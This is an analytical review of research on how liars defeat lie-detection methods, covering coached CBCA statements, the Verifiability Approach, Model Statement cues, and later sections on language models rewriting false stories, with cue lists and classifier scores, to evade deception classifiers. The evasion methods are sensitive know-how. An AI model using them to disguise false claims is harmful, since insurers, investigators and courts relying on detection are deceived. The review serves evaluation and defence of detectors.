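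The comparison also lacks speakers who received no guidance, because Vrij and colleagues told everyone to provide detail. They feared that volunteers with little at stake would otherwise give very poor statements. The 2002 experiment, whose procedure they reused, probably had the same limitation. The instruction to provide detail may already have helped liars more than truth-tellers, in which case coaching weakens the method more than the table shows. Or it may have helped truth-tellers more, since they had real details to add. Of these three experiments, only the very small one from 2000 clearly compared informed liars with liars who had received no advice.

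Disagreement between coders is a smaller worry. The two coders' CBCA totals correlated at 0.66, though the correlation was far lower for some individual criteria, such as self-corrections (0.35) and unusual details (0.09). The team averaged the two totals, which should give a reliability of about 0.8. Random scoring errors of that size would shrink a true d of 0.56 to the observed 0.5. They would shrink d by a similar proportion in both coaching conditions, so they make a change between conditions harder to detect but are unlikely to have created one.

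### Age and social skill

Children aged 6 to 8 had almost the same average Criteria-Based Content Analysis score with light coaching (5.29) as with heavy coaching (5.31). In the older groups, heavy coaching raised the average from 5.63 to 6.94 at ages 11–12, from 6.36 to 7.13 at ages 14–15, and from 6.86 to 7.64 among undergraduates.

Courts use CBCA mostly on children, and a parent in a custody dispute could have a motive to coach one. The result is only somewhat reassuring. The youngest children received simpler coaching that covered only three of the criteria, because some children in the 2002 experiment had plainly not understood the full instructions. Vrij also points out that the coach was a stranger and the children had little time to practise. A trusted adult who rehearsed the story with a child for weeks might well succeed.

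The difference between age groups is uncertain. The interaction between age and coaching was not significant, and by an ordinary two-sided test only the 11- and 12-year-olds improved significantly. Still, if the young children, who made up about a quarter of the sample, really didn't benefit, CBCA may have lost more accuracy among the older speakers than the pooled figures suggest.

Some liars also score higher than others without coaching. Among liars in the 2004 study, socially anxious people had lower CBCA scores (r = −0.39), and people skilled at handling others had higher ones (r = 0.29). Anxiety made practically no difference among truth-tellers. The average for uncoached liars therefore includes some who already talk much like coached liars.

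### Changing words without changing behaviour

An assessor might hope to spot coached liars by their body language. A liar who concentrates on including the right details has less attention for posture and gestures, and might look unnatural.

Caso, Vrij and colleagues (2006), in *Deceptive Responses*, tested this idea with 128 Italian students, who lied or told the truth about whether they had an object. Before the interview, some students learned about verbal cues to lying, some about nonverbal cues, some about both and some about neither. The team expected students who put more effort into controlling their speech to put less into controlling their nonverbal behavior, and vice versa, especially when lying.

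The students adapted what they said to the criteria they had learned, but they did not manage to change their nonverbal behaviour, even when they knew what to change. Those who concentrated on their words moved no differently from the rest, so their behaviour did not give away the coaching. Nor did students speak differently when they concentrated on their movements. Caso and colleagues concluded that verbal countermeasures may well be easier than nonverbal ones, and attributed this to people having more practice at choosing words than at planning gestures.

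Researchers came to prefer verbal cues partly because nonverbal cues are so weakly linked to lying, but speakers can change verbal cues more easily, which is a problem for word-based detectors.

### Whether assessors can allow for coaching

By 2008 Vrij knew of five experiments on countermeasures against CBCA, and concluded that coaching made the method an inefficient way to detect lies. Vrij was an author of the four described here, and the fifth was by Joffe and Yuille (1992), so the evidence comes largely from a single research group, using mild incentives and staged events. The results still carry some weight because they point in the same direction. The 2000 and 2002 experiments both found that CBCA separated truth-tellers from uninformed liars but not from informed ones, and the 2004 scores fit that pattern, though the interaction test did not confirm it. With older children and adults,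 a few minutes of teaching probably removes more than half of CBCA's margin over chance, and perhaps all of it if honest speakers receive no teaching.

Defenders of CBCA object that these experiments tested only part of the procedure used in court. In the full procedure, called Statement Validity Assessment, the expert also goes through a checklist of other influences on the statement and looks for evidence that an adult has coached the child.

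Experts have trouble recognising coaching and adjusting for it, so the checklist is not a good safeguard. The expert in the 2000 experiment was explicitly warned and still believed 60% of the informed liars. Vrij describes a small Swedish study by Gumpert and Lindblad in which experts sometimes mentioned outside influences on a statement but still tended to follow the CBCA result, treating high-quality statements as true. An expert who suspects coaching cannot work out how many points it added, so it makes sense that the original score prevails.

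If assessors can't correct for coaching afterwards, they can instead look for questions and cues that still work when the liar knows about them. Vrij (2020) tested one such interview method and a newer cue, the proportion of complications in an account.

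## Interview methods tested on liars who had read about them

Psychologists have tested three interview methods on liars who knew about them. Two newer methods, the Verifiability Approach and the Strategic Use of Evidence, compare a speaker's words with facts outside the interview. Their designers expected them to be harder to beat than CBCA, since a liar coached on CBCA only has to change the words of a story. The third method, the Model Statement, is a useful comparison because, like CBCA, it looks at the kinds of detail a speaker chooses.

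### Asking for details that someone could check

*Verbal Lie Detection*, the 2022 review by Vrij and colleagues, puts the average effect of the Verifiability Approach at 0.42, or an AUC of 0.62. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* describes the dilemma behind the method. Liars hold back details that an investigator could check, but they also believe that detail sounds honest. They can solve this by giving details that nobody can check. A man who says he spent the afternoon in a park can describe the cold bench and the smell of cut grass at no risk. If he says he paid by card for a coffee at ten past three, his bank's records could expose him.

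The interviewer asks for a full account and often warns the speaker that someone will check it. A coder then marks every detail about what the speaker perceived, where things were and when they happened. A detail counts as verifiable if it describes something the speaker did with an identifiable person, something such a person witnessed, or something a document, phone or camera could have recorded. More verifiable details make the account more credible. The coder judges only whether someone could check a detail, and in experiments usually nobody checks.

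In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) tested the effect of telling speakers that an investigator would check whether their details were verifiable. They collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime, stealing an exam on a university campus, and 43 who had gone about their normal business there. Everyone claimed to have done only normal business, and half were warned about the check before writing. The warning made lies easier to detect because it led truth-tellers, but not liars, to give more verifiable details. Warned truth-tellers gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and warned liars 7.0 (d = 1.14, AUC = 0.79).

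This is the opposite of what coaching did to CBCA, but the gain came from honest people, who could search their memories for a receipt or a witness once they knew it would help. If a liar reads about the method at home and the interviewer gives no warning, honest speakers won't have added such details, so the gap between them and the liar should stay roughly as it was.

Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the warned half of the experiment in a preregistered study of 72 people in the Netherlands. Truth-tellers again gave more verifiable details, 7.2 against 3.8, but d was only 0.50, equivalent to an AUC of 0.64, which is about half as far above chance as in the original experiment. One truthful statement had 43 verifiable details, and without it the confidence interval included zero. The replication also gave truth-tellers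 15 minutes on campus instead of 30, which may have left them with less to report. It had no unwarned group, so it didn't test whether the warning widens the gap.

A replication by outsiders was overdue. Verschuere and colleagues cite a review that found 13 published reports on the method, every one with at least one of its three inventors as a co-author. (Verschuere has long collaborated with two of them.)

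They also found that a plain count of all details, verifiable or not, separated liars from truth-tellers better than the count of verifiable ones, with d = 0.80 in the replication and 1.56 in the original data. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) had first proposed the method in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, after a test with 38 participants. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* credits that test with showing that the quality of details matters more than their number. The better result from a simple count casts doubt on the value of the extra coding, but the warning given to speakers was about verifiability, not length. A coached liar can also easily raise a count of all details, so the coding could still be worthwhile if it holds up better when liars know what the assessor wants.

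### Keeping the evidence back

In the Strategic Use of Evidence, the interviewer asks for the suspect's account before revealing any evidence, because revealing it first would give a guilty suspect the chance to invent an innocent explanation. If a wallet is stolen from a shop and a camera shows the suspect inside, the interviewer asks for an account of the whole afternoon without mentioning the footage. Innocent people tend to say that they went to the shop. Guilty people tend to leave it out, or deny it if the interviewer asks directly. The interviewer then reveals the footage, and the cue to lying is a contradiction between it and the statement. If there are several pieces of evidence, it helps to introduce them gradually, according to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*.

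In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique*, Luke, Hartwig and colleagues (2016) had mock suspects commit a simulated offence or carry out a harmless equivalent. Before the interview, they told some of the suspects about the tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Informed guilty suspects planned differently and were more forthcoming than uninformed ones, but still less forthcoming than innocent suspects. Luke and colleagues describe the change as relatively small.

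The information helped only a little, probably because suspects learn from it that the interviewer may have evidence, but not which evidence. Their safest policy is to admit anything a camera could have recorded or a witness could have seen, including being in the shop. An investigator gains something from that admission, because the suspect has given up part of the lie. But a thief who admits the visit and denies only the theft is still lying about the crime, and the footage no longer contradicts the story.

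Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, favour this general approach over counting cues. They argue that nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue that people can use to detect lies, whereas a contradiction is often obvious to both interviewer and interviewee. But the method requires evidence, and an interviewer who has none must go back to judging the words.

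### A sample answer and three cues

The Model Statement is a recording of someone giving a very detailed account of an unrelated event. The version in the experiments below lasts a minute and a half and describes a day at a motor race. The interviewer asks for a free account, plays the recording, and asks the same question again. The assessor looks mainly at what is new in the second answer.

Hearing the recording makes everyone say more, and liars add about as many details as truth-tellers. What differs is the kind of detail. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* attributes this to strategy, since truth-tellers try to tell everything and liars try to keep things simple. Assessors count three things:

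- Complications are events that make a situation less simple, such as "the boat was cancelled". CBCA has a similar criterion but requires the event to be unexpected.
- Common knowledge details are things anyone could say about a place, such as a visit to the Louvre to see the Mona Lisa.
- Self-handicapping strategies are excuses for not giving information, such as "I didn't book the hotel, so I don't know the address".

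Vrij, Palena and colleagues pooled 14 studies of these cues in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (2021). Truth-tellers gave more complications, with d between 0.51 and 0.62 depending on the part of the interview analysed. Liars gave more common knowledge details (0.40 to 0.46) and more excuses (0.37 to 0.50). These researchers also developed the cues, so the figures warrant the same caution that the Dutch replication suggests for verifiable details.

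Assessors can combine the three counts into the proportion of complications, which is the number of complications divided by the total of all three. An account with six complications, three common knowledge details and one excuse scores 6/10, or 0.6. A liar can raise the score by inventing a complication, such as a cancelled boat. Leaving out a common knowledge detail, such as the Mona Lisa, also raises it and requires no imagination.

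### The 2020 experiment

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, interviewed 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea about a trip. Truth-tellers described a real one. Liars described a city they had never visited, after up to 20 minutes of online research. After preparing, some participants read extracts from articles about the Model Statement, some read about the three cues, some read both and some read neither. The researchers expected liars who had read both to sound like truth-tellers.

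They found no significant sign of this. Truth-tellers had a higher proportion of complications than liars, and the gap did not change significantly with what people had read. The averages are less reassuring. The table compares truth-tellers who had read nothing with each group of liars, using only new material from the second answer.

| What the liars had read | Liars' proportion of complications | d | AUC |
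|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Model Statement | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Three cues | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The truth-tellers averaged 0.76. If the point estimates are right, liars who had read both sets of extracts removed about four fifths of the cue's advantage over chance, much as the team had predicted. But each group had only about 25 people, and the confidence interval for the last d runs from −0.47 to 0.65, so the cue may have stopped working or may not have weakened at all.

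Low statistical power could still explain the null result, although the team ruled it out. The test of whether reading about the cues changed the gap compares four groups of about 50 people each. If a cue with d = 0.5 became useless, a test of that size would give a significant result only about 40% of the time.

Participants who had read about the cues gave about half as many new common knowledge details in the second answer as those who hadn't (0.43 against 0.90), a significant difference. Truth-tellers and liars both gave fewer, so the change didn't clearly help the liars.

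### The 2022 experiments

The information sheet might have been too hard to follow, or the liars might have had too little time to apply it. In *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2022) therefore made the task easier. They added a sentence stating explicitly that a convincing story often includes complications and largely avoids the other two kinds of detail. They also let participants bring notes. Everyone spoke through an interpreter, which gave liars time to think during the translation.

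The first experiment had 209 participants, of whom 118 told the truth and 91 lied. The average numbers of complications follow, with d and the AUC calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The AUCs are rough because the complication counts are skewed.

| What participants had read | Truth-tellers | Liars | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.65 | 2.04 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Model Statement | 6.52 | 3.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
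| Three cues | 7.73 | 4.04 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Both | 8.31 | 3.75 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

Liars who had read about the cues gave twice as many complications as those who had read nothing. The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.55), but the groups had only 24 and 23 people, and the confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.13. The differences among all four groups of liars were not significant.

Another reason for caution about the doubling is that liars who had read only about the Model Statement gave 3.60 complications, although their sheet didn't mention complications. Perhaps learning about the interview encouraged them to say more in general. Or perhaps the 24 uninformed liars were, by chance, an unusually poor group, in which case the cue sheet had less effect than the figures suggest.

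Truth-tellers who read about the cues also gave more complications, so the cue separated the groups as well as before. If liars prepare more than honest people do, however, the relevant comparison is between informed liars (4.04 complications) and uninformed truth-tellers (6.65). That comparison gives d = 0.4 and an AUC of 0.61, about half the original margin, though the groups are too small to show whether the loss is real.

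A simple plausibility rating did better than any of the counts, with d = 1.09. One rater judged on a seven-point scale how likely it was that events had happened as described. Reading about the cues raised the liars' average only from 3.60 to 3.87. Complications contributed to the rating, but making a story plausible is harder than adding a complication such as a cancelled boat. Plausibility is also harder to score consistently, with two raters agreeing at 0.66, against 0.93 for complications.

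The second experiment, with 221 participants, took place online without the Model Statement, and only half of the interviews used an interpreter. Complications rose from 2.38 to 3.25 among liars who had read about the cues and from 3.13 to 4.17 among truth-tellers. Neither rise was significant, and the interpreter made no difference to the liars' success. Complications were a weak cue in this experiment (d = 0.21).

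### How much the liars had learned

A null result is weak evidence if the liars never absorbed the advice. After the first 2022 interview, the team asked participants how each cue relates to lying. Among those who had read about the cues, 72% correctly answered that truth-tellers give more complications, 57% were right about excuses, and only 46% were right about common knowledge details. The options were "true", "false" and "I don't know", so some right answers were probably guesses. In the 2020 experiment, 66% of those who had read about complications were right about them, but so were 47% of those who had read nothing about them.

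Some liars may have understood the advice but not believed it. Liars commonly think that complications make a story sound less sincere, and the 2022 team suspects that a page of academic prose didn't change this belief. Participants also received the sheet at an unhelpful time, after they had prepared their story.

The heavily coached liars in the 2004 blackboard experiment rehearsed with a coach, whereas the liars tested on complications only read about them. The contrast between the vulnerable CBCA and the apparently robust complications therefore partly reflects this difference in preparation. A fair comparison would give liars the same rehearsal for both.

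### The cost of faking a cue

Vrij and colleagues give a different explanation for why some methods should still work on liars who know about them. A liar can freely invent a conversation or a feeling, but a false claim about a card payment has to match the bank's records. Cues tied to checkable facts should therefore be harder to fake than cues based on style.

A small calculation shows how the cost grows. Suppose an investigator checks each false detail with probability p, and a single failed check exposes the lie. A liar who adds k false details escapes with probability

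(1 − p)ᵏ

In Nahari and colleagues' warned groups, liars would have needed about 11 more verifiable details to match the truth-tellers. If each detail has a 5% chance of being checked, a liar who invents all 11 has a 43% chance of being caught. If nobody checks, the liar can invent them without that risk.

The argument depends on the speaker expecting a check. In the Dutch replication, only 46% of participants thought it likely that the interviewer would check their details. Experimenters can't easily obtain camera footage or question witnesses, and volunteers know it. Giving checkable details is also less risky for a liar who has true ones to use. Someone who ate in the cafeteria before stealing the exam can name the cashier.

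Feigned illness is hard for the method to detect because pain leaves no record to check. A genuine patient may have little verifiable detail to offer beyond a doctor's appointment and a prescription, and a feigner can claim to have had both. Verschuere and colleagues cite a 2019 study of fabricated post-traumatic stress in which the method had no effect (d = −0.03). In earlier work by Boskovic and colleagues, feigners who received the warning wrote longer statements than truth-tellers and made up verifiable details. This contradicts the simple claim that liars avoid such details, but it is consistent with liars weighing the risk of being caught, because an invented visit to a pharmacy carries no risk if nobody checks with the pharmacist.

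Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, got a very different result. They asked 410 people in Italy, half of whom had had COVID-19 and half of whom were pretending, to write to their doctor for a sick note. About half of each group were warned that someone might check their details. The warning raised the number of verifiable details from 4.7 to 11.0 among honest writers, but feigners gave only 2.3 or 2.4 whether or not they were warned. Ribatti and colleagues suggest that an infection, unlike chronic pain, is a bounded event with a test date and a quarantine period to refer to.

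This effect is suspiciously large. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, d was 1.1 without the warning and 4.0 with it, and a d of 4.0 implies almost perfect separation between the groups. No other result for a word-based cue in this literature comes close. Participants got no reward for fooling anyone, nobody checked the details they gave, and the first 200 were acquaintances of the experimenters. According to the paper's text, warned feigners also gave a higher share of verifiable details than unwarned ones, but the table shows a lower share, 0.18 against 0.28. The counts agree with the table.

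Even so, the experiment tests whether cues that are harder to fake hold up better, because it counted both total and verifiable details in the same statements. Warned feigners wrote more details in total than unwarned feigners (14.9 against 9.1), but they didn't add any verifiable ones. When feigners are compared with honest writers who had received no warning, as if only the liars had known about the method, warning the feigners lowers d for total details from 1.2 to 0.5, a loss of about three fifths of the margin over chance. For verifiable details, d stays at about 1.1. This is the best answer so far to the objection that a plain count of details works just as well, which may be true only until liars learn that someone is judging their details.

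The second 2022 experiment suggests the opposite. Interviewers asked everyone how someone could check their story, and raters counted the sources people named, such as a hotel email. Liars who had read about the three cues named more sources than liars who hadn't (2.08 against 1.36, p = 0.033), although the sheet contained nothing about sources. Truth-tellers' counts barely changed, so the gap between truth-tellers and liars (d) fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. This was one of six cues the team tested on liars, so the result could easily be due to chance. But a real effect would not be surprising, because a liar can say "I have the photos on my phone" without risk unless the interviewer asks to see them.

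Complications pose the opposite problem for the argument. They are cues of style, so informed liars should have been able to fake them, but the evidence that they did is weak. Evidently, a liar must not only find the cue easy to fake but also learn it, believe that it works and think of something to say. Vrij and colleagues had expected liars to struggle with the last step, since they have to invent problems on a trip that never took place.

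A language model could remove much of that obstacle. It can write a dozen believable mishaps in a city the liar has never seen, though it can't add a payment to a bank's records. *Using large language model–based artificial intelligence (AI) suspects* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that interviewers who practised the Strategic Use of Evidence on suspects simulated by such a model carried the skill over to interviews with mock suspects. A liar could likewise rehearse against a simulated interviewer, which would be much closer to the coaching that defeated CBCA than to reading a leaflet.

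## Rewriting lies to pass a trained text classifier

The liars in the interview experiments had to put the advice into words themselves. Someone who submits a written statement, such as an insurance claim or a product review, can ask a language model to do this. If they can also run the detector, they can check the score and try again before anyone else reads the text. Two recent experiments, both using the remembered and imagined stories in Hippocorpus, measured how often this works against trained classifiers.

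### The stories

Sap, Horvitz and colleagues collected the stories for *Recollection versus Imagination* from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first group wrote 15 to 25 sentences about an event they remembered from the past six months. The second group invented stories from summaries of the first group's, so the two sets share their topics and a classifier can't tell them apart by topic alone.

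The imagined stories were shorter, averaging 274 words against 309, and contained more words about thinking, such as "because" (d = 0.30). Their sentences were also easier to predict from the ones before (d = 0.52). When the first group retold their stories two to three months later, the retellings were slightly more like the imagined stories on all of these measures. A classifier trained on this material may therefore score an honest person who has told a story before as slightly more likely to be lying.

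These are mild lies, because the second group was asked to imagine an event, not to fool anyone. Nobody checked the remembered events either. In their meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.7 points higher when researchers had assigned people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't verify the statements than when they could verify them. The starting accuracies on Hippocorpus may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

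Both teams tested their classifiers on 505 stories held out of training, 262 imagined and 243 remembered. Below, "lies" are imagined stories and "truths" are remembered ones.

### Rewriting for a particular judge

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had OpenAI's language models rewrite the 262 lies and left the true stories unchanged. They tested two classifiers. One counted words and short phrases, ignoring their order, and labelled 64% of the original stories correctly. The other, a small language model that the team had trained further on the labelled stories, got 78% right.

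The team also recruited human judges to rate the stories. Those who rated how truthful each story seemed did no better than chance even on the originals, so rewriting could hardly reduce their accuracy. Others rated only how detailed each story was, because earlier research had found that people detect lies better when they concentrate on that one cue. These judges did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.58.

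In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo rewrote each lie twice, under different instructions, to make it seem truthful to people. The judges who rated detail no longer separated lies from truths significantly, but their accuracy was already low. The word-counting classifier's accuracy stayed at 64% or 65%. The further-trained model did worse only on the rewrites whose instructions said just to sound truthful. Its accuracy on those fell to 71%, and it caught 65% of the lies instead of 80%. When the instructions also asked for details that nobody could check, an idea from the research on verifiable details, it still scored 77%.

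In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote every lie in two ways. For one version, the team told it that human readers would take detail as a sign of honesty. For the other, they told it that a word-counting classifier would judge the story. They also gave it the ten words and phrases the classifier relied on most, many of them about time, such as "ago" and "last", and the classifier's estimate of the probability that the story was true. The table shows each judge's AUC. The figures for the original lies come from the first experiment.

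| Judge | Original lies | Lies rewritten for people | Lies rewritten for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| People rating detail | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Each version of the lies fooled only the judge it was written for. The classifier's accuracy was 51% on the lies rewritten for it and 63% on the lies rewritten for people. The truths were not rewritten, so the classifier correctly classified about the same share of them in both cases, 46% and 47%. It caught 55% of the lies rewritten for it, down from 80% of the originals, but it also labelled 54% of the truths as lies, so its "lie" verdicts no longer helped to tell lies from truths.

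Like a coached speaker, GPT-4o had a list of cues but no way to test a new version. One attempt per story was enough. The changes were also small. Lies rewritten for the classifier averaged 0.95 against their originals on a computed measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, and those rewritten for people averaged 0.91.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that an attack works only if it suits its target, and they report that classifiers were still 63–78% accurate when it didn't. But the 78% is the further-trained model's accuracy on unaltered stories. That model was 71% to 77% accurate on rewritten stories, so untargeted rewriting also lowered its accuracy somewhat.

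The fall to chance was shown for only one classifier, which was already weak. The team chose it partly because they could list the cues it used. They couldn't do this for the further-trained model, so they never attacked it the same way. A liar could still attack such a model by watching its score while rewriting the lie.

### Ten attempts with a score

Pfründer and colleagues shortened the stories to about 500 characters and trained a new classifier on them. The attackers were people recruited online and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. The researchers gave both the classifier's score but no cues, and told them to rewrite a story until the classifier's label flipped, while keeping the story's meaning and approximate length. The attackers had to make truths look false as well as lies look true.

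After exclusions, the team had 501 sequences of rewrites, 223 by people and 278 by Llama. The last column of the table gives the average number of attempts it took to reach the largest fall in the classifier's confidence on a lie.

| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies | Attempts per lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 2.4 |

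People took a median of 26 minutes to finish the task, including the instructions. That is longer than the coaching in the 2004 blackboard experiment, but these people worked out the changes without a teacher.

Llama almost always failed to make a truth look false because, whatever its goal, its rewrites had fewer words about thinking and scored higher on an automated version of Reality Monitoring. Both changes made a text look more truthful to the classifier, which also helps to explain Llama's success with lies. People adjusted the same features up or down to suit the goal. Pfründer and colleagues infer that people have a working knowledge of how lies read, even if they can't put it into words. This is plausible, but the attackers faced only one classifier, and some of their changes may have exploited its peculiarities.

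Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, was less effective than the older Llama 3.3. Its rewrites lowered the classifier's confidence that a statement was a lie by 46 points on average, against 60 for Llama 3.3. The 90.6% result comes from the most successful of the three models the team tried, so a liar using a typical model might do less well.

### How much the score helped

Feedback from the classifier explains less of Llama's success than the experiment's design suggests. Llama's first rewrite of each lie, made before it had any feedback on its own wording, got past the classifier 53.8% of the time. The team also had Llama paraphrase each lie once, using a prompt that didn't mention lies or a detector, and 35.4% of the paraphrases got past.

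Later attempts raised the total from 53.8% to 90.6%, but extra attempts would help even a rewriter that ignored the score. If every attempt had the same independent 53.8% chance of success, the share of lies that passed within three attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.538)³ = 0.90

Llama had up to ten attempts and did no better than that, presumably because some stories were much harder to disguise than others. To measure how much feedback helped, the team would have needed a comparison group that wrote ten versions without seeing scores. Without one, the number of attempts measures how fast a detector fails against a persistent liar, but not how much the liar learns from the scores.

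Hiding the score would therefore give an operator only partial protection, because a liar with a language model and a single attempt would still have had a better than even chance of fooling this classifier.

The plain paraphrases are also evidence against the claim that rewriting must suit its target. Llama had no information about any target, yet more than a third of the lies passed. In the first experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, general rewriting had a smaller effect, causing the further-trained model to miss about a fifth of the lies it would otherwise have caught. This gap is not surprising, because the experiments differ in the classifier, the rewriting model, the length of the stories and the choice of lies to attack. Together they suggest that any rewriting by a language model can weaken some classifiers, and that a list of cues or a few more attempts weakens them much more.

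Someone who asks a language model to fix the grammar of a false insurance claim may get it past a detector without knowing that one exists. Researchers who compare old statements with new ones could then mistake the effect of more people using writing tools for deliberate evasion.

### An AUC of 0.77 with 9% of lies caught

After Llama's rewriting, the classifier caught only 9% of the lies, yet its AUC was 0.77. After people's rewriting, it caught 47% of the lies and its AUC was 0.59. People's rewriting therefore did more harm to the classifier as measured by AUC, although Llama's got a larger share of the lies past it.

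The share of lies caught and the AUC disagree because only the first depends on the cutoff. Suppose the classifier initially gives a certain lie a 10% chance of being true and a certain truth a 90% chance. On average, Llama's best rewrite moved a lie about 59 points towards "true" and a truth about 9 points towards "false". After shifts of that size, the lie scores 69% and the truth 81%. Both are above the cutoff of 50%, so the classifier labels both truthful and misses the lie. But the truth still has the higher score, so the AUC counts the pair as correctly ranked. Across the sample, the classifier labelled 96% of the rewritten truths and 91% of the rewritten lies as truthful.

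A higher cutoff would recover some of the loss. With a cutoff of 75%, the classifier would label both stories in the example correctly. If the scores follow normal curves, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to about 70% accuracy at the best cutoff, compared with the 46% the classifier achieved on Llama's rewrites.

An operator could rarely rely on the higher cutoff. It suits a set of statements that Llama has rewritten, but would accuse many honest people who wrote their own. The AUC is also partly due to the rule that a sequence ended when the label flipped. Llama could not improve a lie that had just crossed 50%, whereas a real liar with attempts left could keep rewriting until the lie scored as high as a typical truth.

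The people's AUC is also misleading. It is low partly because they made half of the truths look false, which few honest speakers would want to do. For an operator worried about liars, the share of lies caught is more useful.

### The wrong baseline

Before any rewriting, the classifier had an AUC of 0.86 on the full test set. Pfründer and colleagues gave the attackers only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so the difference between 0.86 and the 0.77 for Llama doesn't measure how much rewriting reduced the classifier's performance.

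Before rewriting, every truth in that selection had a score of at least 80% for being true, and every lie had at most 20%. Every truth therefore ranked above every lie, so the AUC on these stories was exactly 1. From that baseline, Llama's rewrites removed 46% of the margin over chance, and people's rewrites removed 82%. From a baseline of 0.86, the losses would be 25% and 75%.

The selection could also exaggerate the effect of rewriting. An extreme score is partly luck, and almost any rewording will tend to move it towards the middle. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge this and use the plain paraphrases as a control, which leaves 18.4 percentage points of Llama's first-attempt success attributable to trying to sound truthful.

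Chance probably doesn't explain most of the remaining 35.4% either. If it did, plain paraphrases should have flipped truths about as often as lies, since the truths had equally extreme scores, but they flipped only 0.8% of the truths. The classifier apparently classifies Llama's ordinary prose as truthful, even when Llama isn't asked to make it sound that way.

The 90.6% applies only to lies that the classifier had caught with high confidence. Of all the lies in the test set, 17% had passed without rewriting. Lies caught with less confidence should be easier to disguise, because their scores need to change less. The selection therefore probably doesn't exaggerate how successful liars would be with a random lie.

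### Written stories and real statements

A rewrite defeats a detector only if it preserves the lie. Both teams asked raters whether each story followed realistically from the summary it was based on. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment, rewritten lies were rated about as highly as the originals. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, Llama's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals, but those written by people were rated lower, and the team dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites before the main analysis.

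A summary of two or three sentences is a loose standard for a rewrite. The rewrite can change when somebody left a party and still match a summary that mentions only that they went. This hardly matters in a story about a party, but in an alibi the time they left may be the only false detail.

Nobody questioned the writers afterwards, either. A suspect who hands in a polished statement has to defend it in an interview, including any details a language model added. Loconte points out that typing gives people more time to plan than speaking does, and that investigators often have witnesses repeat their account to check that it stays consistent. The experiments more closely resemble online reviews and claim forms, where the operator may see only the text.

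It's also uncertain how much the classifiers had learned about lying in general. Pfründer and colleagues tried theirs on four other collections, including hotel reviews and transcripts of real trials, and it labelled 51% to 59% of the statements correctly. Much of what it had learned must have been specific to Hippocorpus. An attack on it may therefore succeed by changing features that have little to do with lying, and the same rewrites might not fool an assessor who uses CBCA. But a classifier that relies on such features would be a poor choice for real cases even if nobody attacked it.

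### Retraining on rewritten lies

An operator can respond by adding rewritten lies to the training data, a method called adversarial training. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest producing as many as 1,000 versions of every statement, true and false, and cite work on other kinds of text in which this made classifiers more robust. Loconte also recommends adversarial training. But neither rewriting experiment tested a retrained detector, so it is still unclear how well the method works against rewritten lies.

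Rewriting appears to leave cues that a retrained detector could learn. Pfründer and colleagues trained separate classifiers to distinguish original stories from rewritten ones. These classifiers identified Llama's rewrites almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and people's rewrites less reliably, at 0.73 to 0.83. Rewriting can also strengthen a weak cue. When GPT-4-turbo rewrote lies only to make them sound truthful, it shortened them to 206 words on average, while the truths averaged 311. By the normal-curve formula, a detector that only counted words would have had an AUC of 0.60 on the original stories and 0.83 after this rewriting. A liar could remove the length cue by asking for a longer version.

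However, if the new training data contain rewritten lies but untouched truths, the detector may learn to treat polished prose as false. It would then accuse honest people who had used a language model to correct their English. The original classifier almost never made that mistake, as the result for plainly paraphrased truths shows. To prevent it, the operator would need to include truths rewritten by the same tools, and the detector could then use only the differences that remained between rewritten truths and rewritten lies.

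Fake news research has gone further in this direction. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, designed a detector to withstand false articles that a language model has restyled to read like a reliable publisher's work. *RADAR* (2026) describes training in rounds. A generator rewrites real articles to include false claims, the detector trains on the results, and the generator receives feedback on the detector's judgements before the next round. In some versions the detector can also look up related information, but this is of limited use for personal stories because there is usually nothing to look up about everyday events in a stranger's life.

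A convincing test of retraining would let new liars attack the updated detector, with ten attempts each. High accuracy on the old rewrites would be weak evidence, since the detector has already trained on texts like them. If Llama still needed only two or three attempts per lie, the operator would have gained very little. Retraining would be worthwhile if most liars failed all ten attempts and honest people still passed after the same language model polished their statements.

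## Companies' reports after a list of negative words was published

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and many investors use software to score how negative its language is. A widely used list of the words to count has been online for more than a decade, so a company can score its own drafts for free and spend weeks revising them.

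The score measures tone, which investors treat as a sign of bad news. It doesn't detect lies, since a company that replaces "sales declined" with "sales were lower" has said nothing false. But it can fail in the same way as a lie detector if companies with bad news start to write like companies without any.

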